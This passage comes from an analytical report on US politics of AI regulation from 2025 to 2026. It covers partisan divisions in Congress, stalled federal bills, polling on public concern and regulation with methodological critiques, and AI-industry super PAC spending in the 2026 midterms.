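Mathur then emailed every member to ask whether they agreed with her. Ten gave interviews and 38 more sent statements. She soon received what she calls anxious calls and messages from the press staff of Democrats she had classified as critical, who insisted that their employers had a more nuanced view. One of these Democrats was Dave Min of California, who had warned earlier in the year that AI might cause "a revolution". His statement in reply to her email began with the "tremendous innovation" AI was bringing, and she moved him to the mixed group.

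Her first version put twelve more Democrats in the critical group. If the final figure of nearly 60% means about 80 Democrats, the first version had about 92, or 69%. Judged on their public records alone, Democrats were therefore about as critical of AI as Republicans were positive. Only one Republican office asked for a change, from mixed to very positive.

It is unclear which version is more accurate. The members know their own opinions best, but they also knew that a journalist was about to publish a label five months before an election. The requests show at least that many Democrats did not want a reputation for being against AI. Mathur thinks campaign money from the industry and fear of falling behind China are possible reasons.

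She admits that her method was subjective, and its categories also mix opinions about the technology with opinions about rules. A member who sponsored a bill to protect state AI laws would probably count as critical of AI, though a person can admire AI and still want states to regulate it. A member who wanted faster permits for data centres would probably count as positive, even if they disliked AI companies and wanted cheap electricity. The safety-versus-innovation framing has the same problem, so the database may make the parties look more like two camps than they are.

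It also leaves out more than half of Congress. Members who have said little about AI probably hold weaker views, so including them would probably make the parties look less divided. But the gap is too wide for these problems to account for all of it. Even if a third of the Republicans classified as positive belonged in the mixed group, Republicans would still be about three times as likely as Democrats to be positive.

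Several members described the division in similar terms. Troy Downing, a Montana Republican, said that he wanted a "more permissive environment" and that Democrats preferred stricter regulation. Vince Fong, a California Republican, thought regulating now would "stifle innovation". Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, complained that nobody was protecting people from the cost of data centres or from chatbots that said dangerous things to children.

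Members of both parties attributed much of the change to Trump. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, said the president's hands-off approach had "really set things back in Congress", and Fong called Trump's leadership critical. Both had obvious partisan motives for their judgments, but they agreed that he was influential. The timing fits their account, since Republicans on the House task force were still signing joint recommendations a month before Trump took office.

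### How a 99–1 vote and a party split can both be real

The Senate voted almost unanimously to reject the moratorium less than a year before Mathur found most Republicans and most Democrats on opposite sides. In 2025 the House also voted 409 to 2 for the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images. Both votes are consistent with the database, because members vote on particular proposals, not on AI as a whole.

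In a simplified model of voting, members who disagree about AI regulation can still vote the same way. Policies lie on a scale from 0, where no government may regulate AI, to 10, where every developer needs a licence, and each member votes for whichever option is closer to the policy they prefer. The typical Republican in this model prefers 3 and the typical Democrat prefers 7. Existing law, with a few state rules and hardly any federal ones, is at 2. A moratorium on state laws would move policy to about 0, which is further than 2 from what either member prefers, so both vote against it.

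Now suppose someone proposes a federal licensing plan at 6. The Republican is one step from existing law and three steps from the plan, so he votes no. The Democrat is five steps from existing law and one from the plan, so she votes yes. The two have now cast one unanimous vote and one party-line vote without changing their opinions.

The Take It Down Act succeeded for a related reason. It punishes people who misuse a technology and requires websites to remove the resulting images, but places no duties on companies that develop AI. Even Andreessen had argued that the government should deal with AI misuse by punishing the people responsible. A Republican could vote for the act without accepting that developers need supervision.

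Party leaders seldom schedule a vote that will divide their own members or that they expect to lose, so the bills on which the parties differ most may never reach the floor. Blumenthal and Hawley's licensing plan never did. Recorded votes therefore tend to make the parties look more united than they are. Statements to journalists may make them look more divided, because a politician can make a strong statement without having to face the effects of the resulting law.

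### The administration reconsiders

In spring 2026 the White House began to consider the sort of oversight it had rejected a year earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute had found in tests that new models from Anthropic and OpenAI could help people with little skill carry out extensive cyberattacks, and both companies were withholding the models from the general public. The New York Times reported that Trump's team was considering a government review of models before release. Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's main economic advisers, compared the idea to the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

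Kevin Frazier (2026), a law lecturer and senior fellow at the free-market Abundance Institute, argued in *The End of the AI Binary* that the debate between accelerationists and doomers had ended in May 2026. Until then, he wrote, the administration had been firmly on the accelerationist side, and he cited Vance's Paris speech and the task force against state laws as evidence. He called the division "always a false choice", arguing that a person could want AI to spread quickly and still refuse to release powerful hacking tools into a country whose hospitals and water systems could not defend themselves.

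Frazier's support for compulsory vetting carries some weight because his institute usually argues for less regulation. But he thought the president had no legal power to require it and Congress would have to pass a law. Conservatives had objected to Biden's order on similar grounds.

In early June Trump signed an order that added some oversight of AI companies. Around the same time Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill. It offered Republicans a three-year freeze on state laws on AI development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and offered Democrats mandatory audits of the largest developers twice a year. The bill would also have written existing federal AI programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

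House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). One safety group thought the draft did too little about advanced AI. Democrats would have had to give up existing state laws in exchange for proposed federal audits, and trust the Trump administration to enforce them.

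### The Senate talks of September 2026

Pressure on Congress increased in September, when the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development, even though the industry was usually seen as favoring faster development. Trump did not change his position. Speaking in Ireland, he blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would never happen, and added, "Whoever wins AI wins."

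Sacks, who had left his White House post, replied that companies worried about moving too fast could slow down, and Johnson agreed with him. The argument points to a tension in the companies' position, but it does not show that they were insincere. If one company slows down alone, it loses customers and its competitors build the dangerous system anyway. A company that feared the technology could therefore keep developing it quickly and also want a rule that applied to everyone.

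*Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) lists a range of positions but describes the choice in Washington as "Let 'er rip vs. hit the brakes". Frazier had declared such binaries dead four months earlier.

| | What they wanted in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Donald Trump, Republican | Faster building, less regulation and victory over China |
| Mike Johnson, Republican | A summit with the companies before any law |
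| Mike Rogers, Republican Senate candidate in Michigan | Slower development, so that government could catch up |
| John Thune, Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, Democrat | A duty on companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them |
| Ruben Gallego, Democrat | A bipartisan committee with power to demand evidence |
| Chris Van Hollen, Democrat | Federal safety reviews of OpenAI's models |
| Bernie Sanders, independent, and Greg Casar, Democrat | A ban on superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years |

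Hawley had also begun an investigation into existential risk. The Republicans on this list disagreed with one another about as much as they did with some Democrats. Thune was the Senate majority leader, so his plan was not a fringe effort. Rogers, a Trump ally in a closely contested state, had asked for a slowdown.

The most ambitious proposal, a draft that came out of Senate negotiations, would give AI companies a legal duty of care, allow the federal government to block the release of unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It was considerably stricter than Biden's order, which only made companies report their test results and which Republicans had promised to repeal, saying it hindered innovation.

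The talks had stalled by 29 September, when Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz and Klobuchar both expected no committee action before the November election. Cruz said he was frustrated. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure Congress might still pass before the election was a weak one on the cost of electricity.

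By late 2026 the parties were arguing less about whether the federal government should act than about what Democrats should get in return for giving up state laws. Each party had some reason to wait, since Democrats could hope to win seats and get better terms, and Republicans could expect Trump to veto anything he disliked.

### After the election

Democrats won both chambers and will take control in January 2027. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that in December two House Democrats, George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer, joined Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, to launch a House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Whitesides complained that people in Washington too often presented the debate as a choice between doing nothing and banning AI, which he called "a false choice". The caucus's name pairs safety with innovation,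 as Schumer had done in 2023.

Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who was about to leave the House, expected little from Congress. He thought AI executives would write any new rules themselves and pay for the campaigns of the politicians who passed them. This is the regulatory capture argument, but Massie blamed the whole industry and wanted a president willing to act against it. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, was more hopeful and thought the new majorities could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, even if state laws still differed.

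Trump's term runs until January 2029. Until then, Democrats can pass a federal AI law only if he signs it or a large number of Republicans vote with them to override his veto. An override requires two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes.

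## Public opinion surveys and survey experiments

Voters did not divide over AI the way politicians did. In June 2026, NOTUS classified nearly 70% of the congressional Republicans in its database as positive towards AI. That month, only about one in ten Republicans nationwide told the nonpartisan Pew Research Center that they were more excited than concerned about AI. But Republican and Democratic voters have swapped positions on several questions since 2023, and some of those changes look like reactions to who runs the government.

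Polls on AI measure different attitudes. A voter may worry about AI and want strict rules for it, but doubt that the present government will write good ones. A pollster who asked her only about trust in the government could mistake her for an opponent of regulation.

### Concern about AI

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since, according to Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) gives the figures by party up to 2025, and *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser,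 2026) gives them for 2026.

| More concerned than excited | Republicans | Democrats | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | 52% |
| June 2025 (5,023 adults) | 50% | 51% | 50% |
| June 2026 (3,488 adults) | 49% | 56% | 52% |

(Pew counts independents who lean towards a party with that party.)

The share of Americans worried about AI was the same in 2023 and 2026, but the parties swapped places. Republicans were the more worried group in 2023, and Democrats were in 2026. Because overall worry did not rise, this is sorting. The gap between the parties' voters also narrowed, from 13 points in 2023, when Blumenthal and Hawley were planning to license AI models together, to 7 points in 2026.

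The 7-point gap is probably real. Pew Research Center (2026) gives a margin of error of 1.8 points for all adults in the June 2026 survey. The margin for a difference between two halves of a sample is about twice as large, so sampling error alone would seldom produce a gap of more than 4 points. The 1-point gap in 2025 could easily be due to chance.

Republican concern fell between 2023 and 2025, which fits the daily polling in *Support for AI Development* that put the parties' crossover near the November 2024 election. Democrats' concern had already risen from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023, before the national party had a position on AI for its voters to follow. Part of that rise may come from a change in wording, since Pew's 2021 question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and included a short definition.

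Roser compared Pew's question with those of four other pollsters that also recruited people at random, and all five found more Americans negative than positive about AI. The share who were positive depended heavily on the answer options. In Pew's survey, 9% were more excited than concerned and 37% chose the middle answer. When Quinnipiac University asked in March 2026 whether AI would do more harm or more good, 34% said good and 55% said harm.

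Many Democrats and Republicans also fear catastrophe. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, by Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, reports that political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst found in April 2025 that 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought AI would threaten the future of humanity. In a Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival. Respondents can easily say they are "somewhat concerned" about something that could "potentially" happen, so this result may not support Roser's interpretation that 73% believe there is such a risk.

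The partisan gap appears wider in how strongly people feel. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* reported in September 2026 that 53% of Democrats called AI's risks "very serious", compared with 29% of Republicans. YouGov surveys volunteers from its online panel. Roser left such polls out of his comparison because they can be badly wrong. One found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while Pew found 3% when it put the question to a randomly recruited panel. Careless answers are unlikely to explain YouGov's party gap, because people who click at random, whichever party they claim to support, would make the parties look more alike.

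### Trust in the government and the companies

The parties' largest reversal is in their views of the government. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) compares answers from 2024, under President Biden, with those of 5,119 adults surveyed in February 2026, under President Trump.

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Democrats, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2026 |
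|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 54% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 59% | 53% | 65% |

In 2024 Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to lack confidence in the government to regulate AI, but by 2026 Democrats were the more likely, by 13 points. The change had begun by March 2025, two months after Trump took office, when Anderson and Bishop found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. More Democrats (54%) trusted the European Union to do so.

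Anderson and Bishop concluded that Republicans and Democrats were equally concerned about AI but differed on regulation. That is accurate only if "regulation" means trust in the regulator. People generally trust the government more when their own party runs it, whatever the subject. The survey question also doesn't define effective regulation, so one Republican might be confident because he expects Trump to control AI companies, and another because he expects Trump to leave them alone.

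The figures on companies are more informative, because no election changed who ran Google or OpenAI. In both 2024 and 2026, 59% of Americans lacked confidence in AI companies. Republicans and Democrats were almost equally likely to lack confidence in 2024 but were 12 points apart in 2026, so here too opinion had divided along party lines while the overall level stayed the same.

### Support for regulation

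Opinion on regulation itself is harder to track over time because pollsters kept changing their questions. The best starting point is a July 2023 survey by Pew Research Center (2023), which asked the 3,813 respondents who had heard of ChatGPT whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating chatbots or not far enough. Of these, 67% chose "not far enough" and 31% "too far". According to Governing, 39% of Republicans and a quarter of Democrats feared that the government would go too far. Republicans that summer were more worried than Democrats both about AI and about too much regulation, which does not fit a division of the parties into a safety camp and an innovation camp.

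Other early polls found modest partisan differences. In January 2023, 65% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans told YouGov that they supported regulating algorithms used for decisions such as hiring and mortgages, according to Voice of the People's *Current Polling on the Government's Role in Regulating AI*. That May, Data for Progress, a progressive group, found support across party lines for a federal AI agency. Kacholia's *Voters Are Concerned About ChatGPT and Support More Regulation of AI* also reported slightly more support for antitrust action against big technology companies among Republicans (67%) than among Democrats (64%).

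Pollsters have asked about regulation in many more ways since 2025. Eichen and colleagues asked whether the government should strictly regulate AI. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 adults whether the government had done too little to regulate it. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, covers whether people want more regulation or less. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked 1,202 adults about particular measures, and Government Technology reported the results in *Report Finds Bipartisan Agreement on Government AI Regulation*. The AI Policy Institute, the pro-regulation think tank that had polled Californians on SB 1047, also asked about particular measures in a survey of 1,007 likely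 voters, which Cawley described in *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026).

| Position | Date | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government should strictly regulate AI | April 2025 | 66% | 54% |
| AI that makes decisions in areas such as hiring should pass a government test before use | July–August 2025 | 81% | 84% |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | February–March 2026 | 77% | 53% |
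| AI needs regulatory guardrails | June 2026 | 82% | 77% |
| Safety tests before release should be mandatory | June 2026 | 72% | 72% |
| There should be more regulation of AI | October 2026 | 74% | 61% |

Most Republicans took the pro-regulation side every time. The gap between the parties ranged from zero to 24 points and depended more on the question than on the date. The parties hardly differed on specific safeguards. The gap was widest when Annenberg asked people to judge what the government had done. Republicans ran the government by then, so a Republican who answered "too little" was criticising their own party.

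Jacobson and colleagues found a similar pattern among state legislators, but with a much wider partisan gap: 29 points over formal regulation, compared with 12 points among the public in Eichen and colleagues' poll. The comparison is rough because the surveys used different questions in different years and very few legislators answered.

Eichen and colleagues go further and argue that Democrats and Republicans are "of one mind", because party made no significant difference once they adjusted for income, age, ideology and other characteristics. This claim is too strong. Most Republicans are conservative and most Democrats are not, so adjusting for ideology removes much of what separates the parties. The adjusted result may mean that conservatism, rather than party membership, makes people warier of regulation, which would support the ideological explanation of the split, but the 12-point gap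 between the parties remains.

### How wording changes the answers

Most survey questions about regulation don't mention tradeoffs, so high support shows that respondents like the idea of more rules but doesn't measure how much they would give up for them.

This problem is most acute in polls by advocacy groups. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that companies should not build AI until they could control it, and more than 80% of each party wanted a guaranteed off switch. Respondents are unlikely to argue for an AI that nobody can switch off. Experts instead disagree about whether developers can already control their systems, what an off switch would involve and how long people would have to wait.

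Wording may also explain why some polls show such lopsided support for slowing AI down. TIME reported that in earlier polls by the institute, 82% of Americans preferred to slow development because of the risk of catastrophe, while 8% wanted to speed it up. In February 2026, Pew offered "at about the right pace" and "not sure" as answers, and a smaller but still large majority, 63%, said AI was advancing too quickly. The institute's figures make opponents of a slowdown look like a fringe, but Pew found that more than a third of adults either were content with the pace or had no opinion. Only 2% told Pew that AI was advancing too slowly, so few voters of any party want faster development.

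University of Maryland researchers paid more attention to the drawbacks of regulation, and they brief people on the debate before asking for an opinion. The questionnaire from the Program for Public Consultation (2024) describes competing approaches to the government's role. In the 2025 survey, respondents acknowledged that regulation could affect the speed of innovation, but large majorities of both parties still favoured testing and auditing AI used for decisions and banning deepfakes in political advertisements. Hardly anyone reads a balanced briefing before voting, so this method is better at showing what people would think after hearing both sides than what they will think during a campaign.

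In March 2025, Change Research, a polling firm that works mainly for Democrats and progressive groups, asked 2,299 registered voters to choose between two approaches to AI regulation. One was strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if they slowed innovation. The other was fewer rules to promote innovation and competitiveness, even if that meant more risk. According to Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*, 62% chose strict rules and 20% chose fewer. Support for strict rules was highest among Democrats, but most Republicans and independents also preferred them.

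This is better evidence than answers to a question with no trade-off, because each option had a drawback. But "slows innovation" is vague. It could mean waiting an extra month for a better chatbot or an extra year for a cancer drug, and a respondent who pictured the drug might answer differently. Andreessen's argument that delay kills people depends on delays of the second kind. Even so, the result counts against the idea that merely hearing the trade-off makes Republicans favour innovation.

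Voters may not see a trade-off between AI safety and innovation unless a pollster presents one. The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked 2,140 adults in September 2026 what the government's priorities for AI should be. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans put a high priority on keeping AI under human control, and the same was true of promoting innovation. The parties differed more over the environment and competition with other countries.

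### The China version of the trade-off

Competition with China seems to divide voters more than innovation does. In Change Research's March 2025 survey, 80% of Republicans thought it was worth trying to keep America's lead over China in AI, compared with 53% of Democrats. In April 2026 the firm asked 2,702 registered voters about stricter rules that might let China take the lead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, by Swartz, reports that a majority still wanted the rules, but that the parties clearly differed. Swartz says only that more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. A year earlier, strict rules had majority support in every party.

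Mentioning China may have reduced Republican support, but a year of Trump's presidency had also passed between the surveys. Only a survey that assigned the two wordings at random could separate these effects.

*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico survey in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk, and Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritise keeping the lead. In May 2026, Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act alone. Voters largely agreed that AI needed regulation, but six in ten Democrats chose coordination and six in ten Republicans chose acting alone.

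The parties disagreed about international cooperation and national strength before AI became an issue. In Jacobson and colleagues' terms, China is a partisan trigger because it makes AI a matter of foreign policy. A Republican politician who wants his voters to reject an AI rule may therefore do better to warn them about China than about lost innovation.

### The Institute for Family Studies survey

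The Institute for Family Studies, which had campaigned against blocking state AI laws, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, using a national sample and extra samples from five Republican-leaning states (Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee and Utah) and closely contested Michigan. Its January 2026 report, *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), found that 36% of voters saw AI as a big threat, 35% as concerning, 21% as intriguing and 8% as exciting.

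They also asked voters to react to five quotations without saying who had written them. The order was random.

| Source | Main point of the quotation | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must use moral judgement and respect life | 60% |
| Josh Hawley | AI works against working people and serves a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will improve lives enormously by speeding up science | 38% |
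| David Sacks | America must help its AI companies win by cutting red tape and building infrastructure | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen | AI may be civilisation's best creation, and spreading it is a moral obligation | 32% |

Disagreement was 18% for Altman's statement, 21% for Sacks's and 31% for Andreessen's. Almost equal numbers of voters agreed and disagreed with Andreessen's claim, while Altman's more modestly optimistic one had twice as many supporters as opponents. The largest group often took no side, with about 44% neither agreeing nor disagreeing with Altman's statement and the same share with Sacks's.

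Toscano and Stone conclude that Americans are sceptical of accelerationism. Responses to the Andreessen quotation support this, but more respondents agreed than disagreed with the Sacks quotation. The ranking also partly reflects how easy each statement is to accept. Few people object to moral judgement, and an accelerationist could agree with the pope's statement without changing any policy views. Hawley's result is stronger evidence, because his statement harshly attacked AI and still drew more agreement than any of the three favourable ones.

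Leaving out the names was a good way to see how people respond to the language without a party cue. But Toscano and Stone measured agreement with each statement, not whether reading it changed anyone's opinion of AI rules. To learn whether rhetoric pushes the parties apart, they would have had to show different quotations to randomly assigned groups, ask everyone the same policy question afterwards and compare Democrats with Republicans.

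About 80% of respondents wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children, 76% wanted employers to report layoffs caused by AI, and 62% thought state governments should be free to regulate AI. Support was strong among both Trump and Harris voters. Around 70% supported major penalties for a company whose AI persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, instructed a terrorist or shut down a power plant, but only 43% did for one whose AI gave a student wrong answers. Respondents who simply wanted to punish AI companies would probably have distinguished less between these harms.

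Toscano and Stone acknowledge that their institute had warned against preemption, and they say they tried to word the survey neutrally. As evidence, they cite respondents who complained that the survey was biased in favour of AI. These complaints are weak evidence, because people who write comments usually have strong opinions.

### Testing candidates' positions

The institute's survey also included an experiment on voting. Each respondent read about one 2026 candidate for Congress in their district, whose party (Democratic or Republican) and policy position were chosen at random. The three possible positions were making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation of AI, and speeding up permits for power plants to supply AI data centres. Respondents said whether this would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate, and the researchers subtracted the "less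 likely" share from the "more likely" share.

Random assignment should make the groups who read about different candidates alike in every other way. If a Republican candidate who supports preemption does worse than one who supports liability, the difference in position probably caused it.

Supporting liability for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. Harris voters reacted badly to candidates who favoured preemption or faster power-plant permits, while Trump voters nationally were roughly neutral on both. But Trump voters in the states he had won by the largest margins turned sharply against Republican candidates who supported preemption, while Republican voters in the most Democratic states favoured them.

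If the red-state result is right, some of Trump's most loyal voters objected to a policy he was promoting through an executive order. That would fit Marsha Blackburn's vote against the moratorium and count against the view that Republican voters simply adopt their president's position.

The result is fragile, though. Toscano and Stone grouped all the states into red, blue and purple after noticing that Republicans in their six chosen states differed from those elsewhere. Researchers who look for subgroup differences are more likely to find one that arose by chance. The subgroups were also small. Spreading 6,200 people evenly over six kinds of candidate, three kinds of state and two political leanings would leave about 170 in each, and a percentage based on 170 people can easily be off by 7 points. The extra interviews in Republican states make the red-state figures somewhat more reliable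 than the blue-state ones.

Above all, respondents were predicting their own behaviour after learning one fact about an imaginary candidate. In a real election they would also know the candidate's views on taxes, abortion and Trump. Toscano and Stone advise taking reports of vote-switching "with a grain of salt". Their conclusion that no pro-AI position wins votes is too strong, because their experiment found that Republicans in blue states favoured candidates who supported preemption.

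### The reputation of AI companies

The May 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of well-known companies by reputation, suggested that the AI industry was becoming associated with one party. Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. John Gerzema, the head of the Harris Poll, said that big technology companies had leaned left in his surveys for a decade and that nearly all the AI firms had now moved to the right.

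Anthropic was the exception, with a gap of 1 point. It had angered the Trump administration by refusing to remove safeguards against the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The small gap could mean that the dispute reduced Republican goodwill towards the company or increased Democratic goodwill, but The Washington Times (2026) noted that Anthropic was new to the ranking, so there is no earlier score to compare.

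Harris interviewed 18,523 people between 13 February and 3 March, but only about 325 of them rated each company. If 130 of those were Republicans and 130 were Democrats, and individual ratings typically varied by 20 points on the 100-point scale, the gap between the parties would have a margin of error of about 5 points. OpenAI's 12-point gap is well above that, but Anthropic's true gap could be several points in either direction. Harris also changed its formula in 2026, dropping innovation and values, among other things, and adding relevance. The change moved companies' overall scores by only 0.1 points on average, but it could have affected Democrats' and Republicans' ratings differently.

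In separate interviews that spring, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats told Harris that their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. Axios suggested that Trump's embrace of the industry may have reassured his supporters, and that young people, who lean Democratic, fear for their first jobs. Judging by Pew's figures, young people's fears can explain some of the change among Democrats but probably not most of it. Concern among adults under 30 rose from 42% to 55% between 2023 and 2026. If they make up a quarter of Democrats, that would have added roughly 3 points to concern among Democrats overall, which rose by 10 points.

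### Are voters following their parties?

A direct test of party cues would change only the politician's name attached to a policy. A researcher could ask everyone about a law requiring safety tests, tell a randomly chosen third that Trump opposes it and another third that Hawley supports it, and give the rest no name. If 60% of Republicans supported the law without a name and 45% did after hearing that Trump opposed it, the cue would have lowered support by 15 percentage points. Reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take around 400 Republicans in each group. The researcher would also check whether Democrats became more supportive of the law after hearing that Trump opposed it.

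Toscano and Stone's experiment comes close to this design because they varied the candidate's party. But they asked about voting for a person, and a Republican may vote for a Republican whose AI policy he dislikes. Their results therefore don't show how many Republicans would keep supporting a safety law if Trump campaigned against it by name. Almost every poll of voters on AI regulation has the same limitation, since respondents usually judge a policy without knowing which politicians support it.

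Trends over time only partly show whether partisan cues shape opinion on AI. Republicans and Democrats switched places on which party trusted the government more to regulate AI when the presidency changed hands. Confidence in AI companies split along party lines after several industry leaders allied themselves with Trump, as did opinions of OpenAI. Partisan cues are a plausible cause of both changes, but Republicans, and Democrats who dislike Elon Musk, may also have formed their own opinions from watching the industry's leaders.

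Support for AI regulation has been much steadier. In October 2026, after Trump had argued against regulation for almost three years, Navigator Research found that 61% of Republicans wanted more of it. Among all Americans, 66% wanted more, up six points since December 2025, and only 12% wanted less. Republicans had also heard Hawley and Blackburn argue for regulation, which may have weakened Trump's influence on their views. Republican support might also have been higher without his opposition.

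Neither party had convinced the public that it would handle AI well. In the AP-NORC poll, 31% approved of what Trump was doing about AI. When asked which party would do a better job, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats the same month. However, Rasmussen polls voters rather than all adults, and results on this kind of question depend on whether respondents can choose "neither".

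Republican politicians could differ from their voters on AI partly because few people chose candidates based on it. Navigator Research found that Americans increasingly wanted the president and Congress to prioritise AI, but still ranked it behind inflation and the economy. A senator who opposed a popular safety rule risked little as long as his voters cared more about prices, and he might gain support from donors who cared a great deal about AI.

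## Campaign spending and the 2026 elections

Some of those donors spent heavily on the congressional elections of November 2026, mainly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Party predicted the results much better than AI money did, which suggests that the safety and innovation camps had not become electoral blocs that voted on AI regardless of party.

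Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, reports $72.3 million in spending up to 6 November. Groups that wanted light regulation spent $27.9 million, and groups that wanted stronger safeguards spent $44.4 million, about 59% more. Transformer, a news site about AI, compiled the figures from federal election filings. The writer Molly White, who runs another tracker, counted $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

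Gage directs the Higher Ground Institute, a nonprofit associated with Higher Ground Labs, which invests in technology for Democratic and progressive campaigns. Her guide takes its results from public records and news reports, but its publisher has some reason to credit groups that helped Democrats.

### The networks and their donors

Leading the Future, the main network on the industry's side, launched in August 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million. The network favors light regulation and a single federal law that overrides state AI laws. It carried out the plan Horowitz had announced in 2023 to support or oppose candidates based on technology alone.

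The super PAC reported raising $125 million in the second half of 2025, but that total includes money for affiliated nonprofits, according to NOTUS (2026). Its own filings showed $50.8 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026).

Public First formed a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. It wants binding rules for the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. That condition may have little effect, because a group whose other costs are covered can spend more of its remaining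 money on campaigns.

Neither network is fully open about its donors. Public First Action does not have to name its donors, and as of April 2026 it had disclosed only Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleged that this broke disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's investigation for The Intercept.

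Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, spent money mainly to defeat candidates. Guardrails Alliance gets its funds from AI company employees and from teachers' and professors' unions. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, leads Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy. Gage calls both groups populist because they object mainly to who controls AI. They want politicians to fear taking the AI industry's money and Democrats to become the party that stands up to the industry.

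### Why the big networks backed both parties

Leading the Future has one super PAC for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. It gave each $10 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Public First has a similar pair, called Jobs and Democracy, and Defending Our Values.

Leading the Future copied this arrangement from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. In 2024 Fairshake spent millions to punish a few opponents and gave money to friendly or persuadable candidates in both parties. The method suits an industry that wants a law from Congress, since most bills need votes from both parties and neither can count on holding a majority. It also suits safe seats, where the primary decides who goes to Congress. Public First had a further reason to work with both parties, because it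 thought rules on dangerous AI would be secure only if both supported them.

The networks also wanted to send a message to politicians who were not on the ballot. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who founded a left-of-centre technology trade group, described that message in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). He said Leading the Future was warning politicians that it would attack anyone who regulated AI without consulting the industry, while Public First was promising to defend them.

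Spending was less evenly split between the parties than the committees were. By late October, pro-industry groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). If the Democratic figure includes the $8 million that Leading the Future spent to defeat one New York Democrat, at most $3 million went to supporting Democrats. Groups sceptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats.

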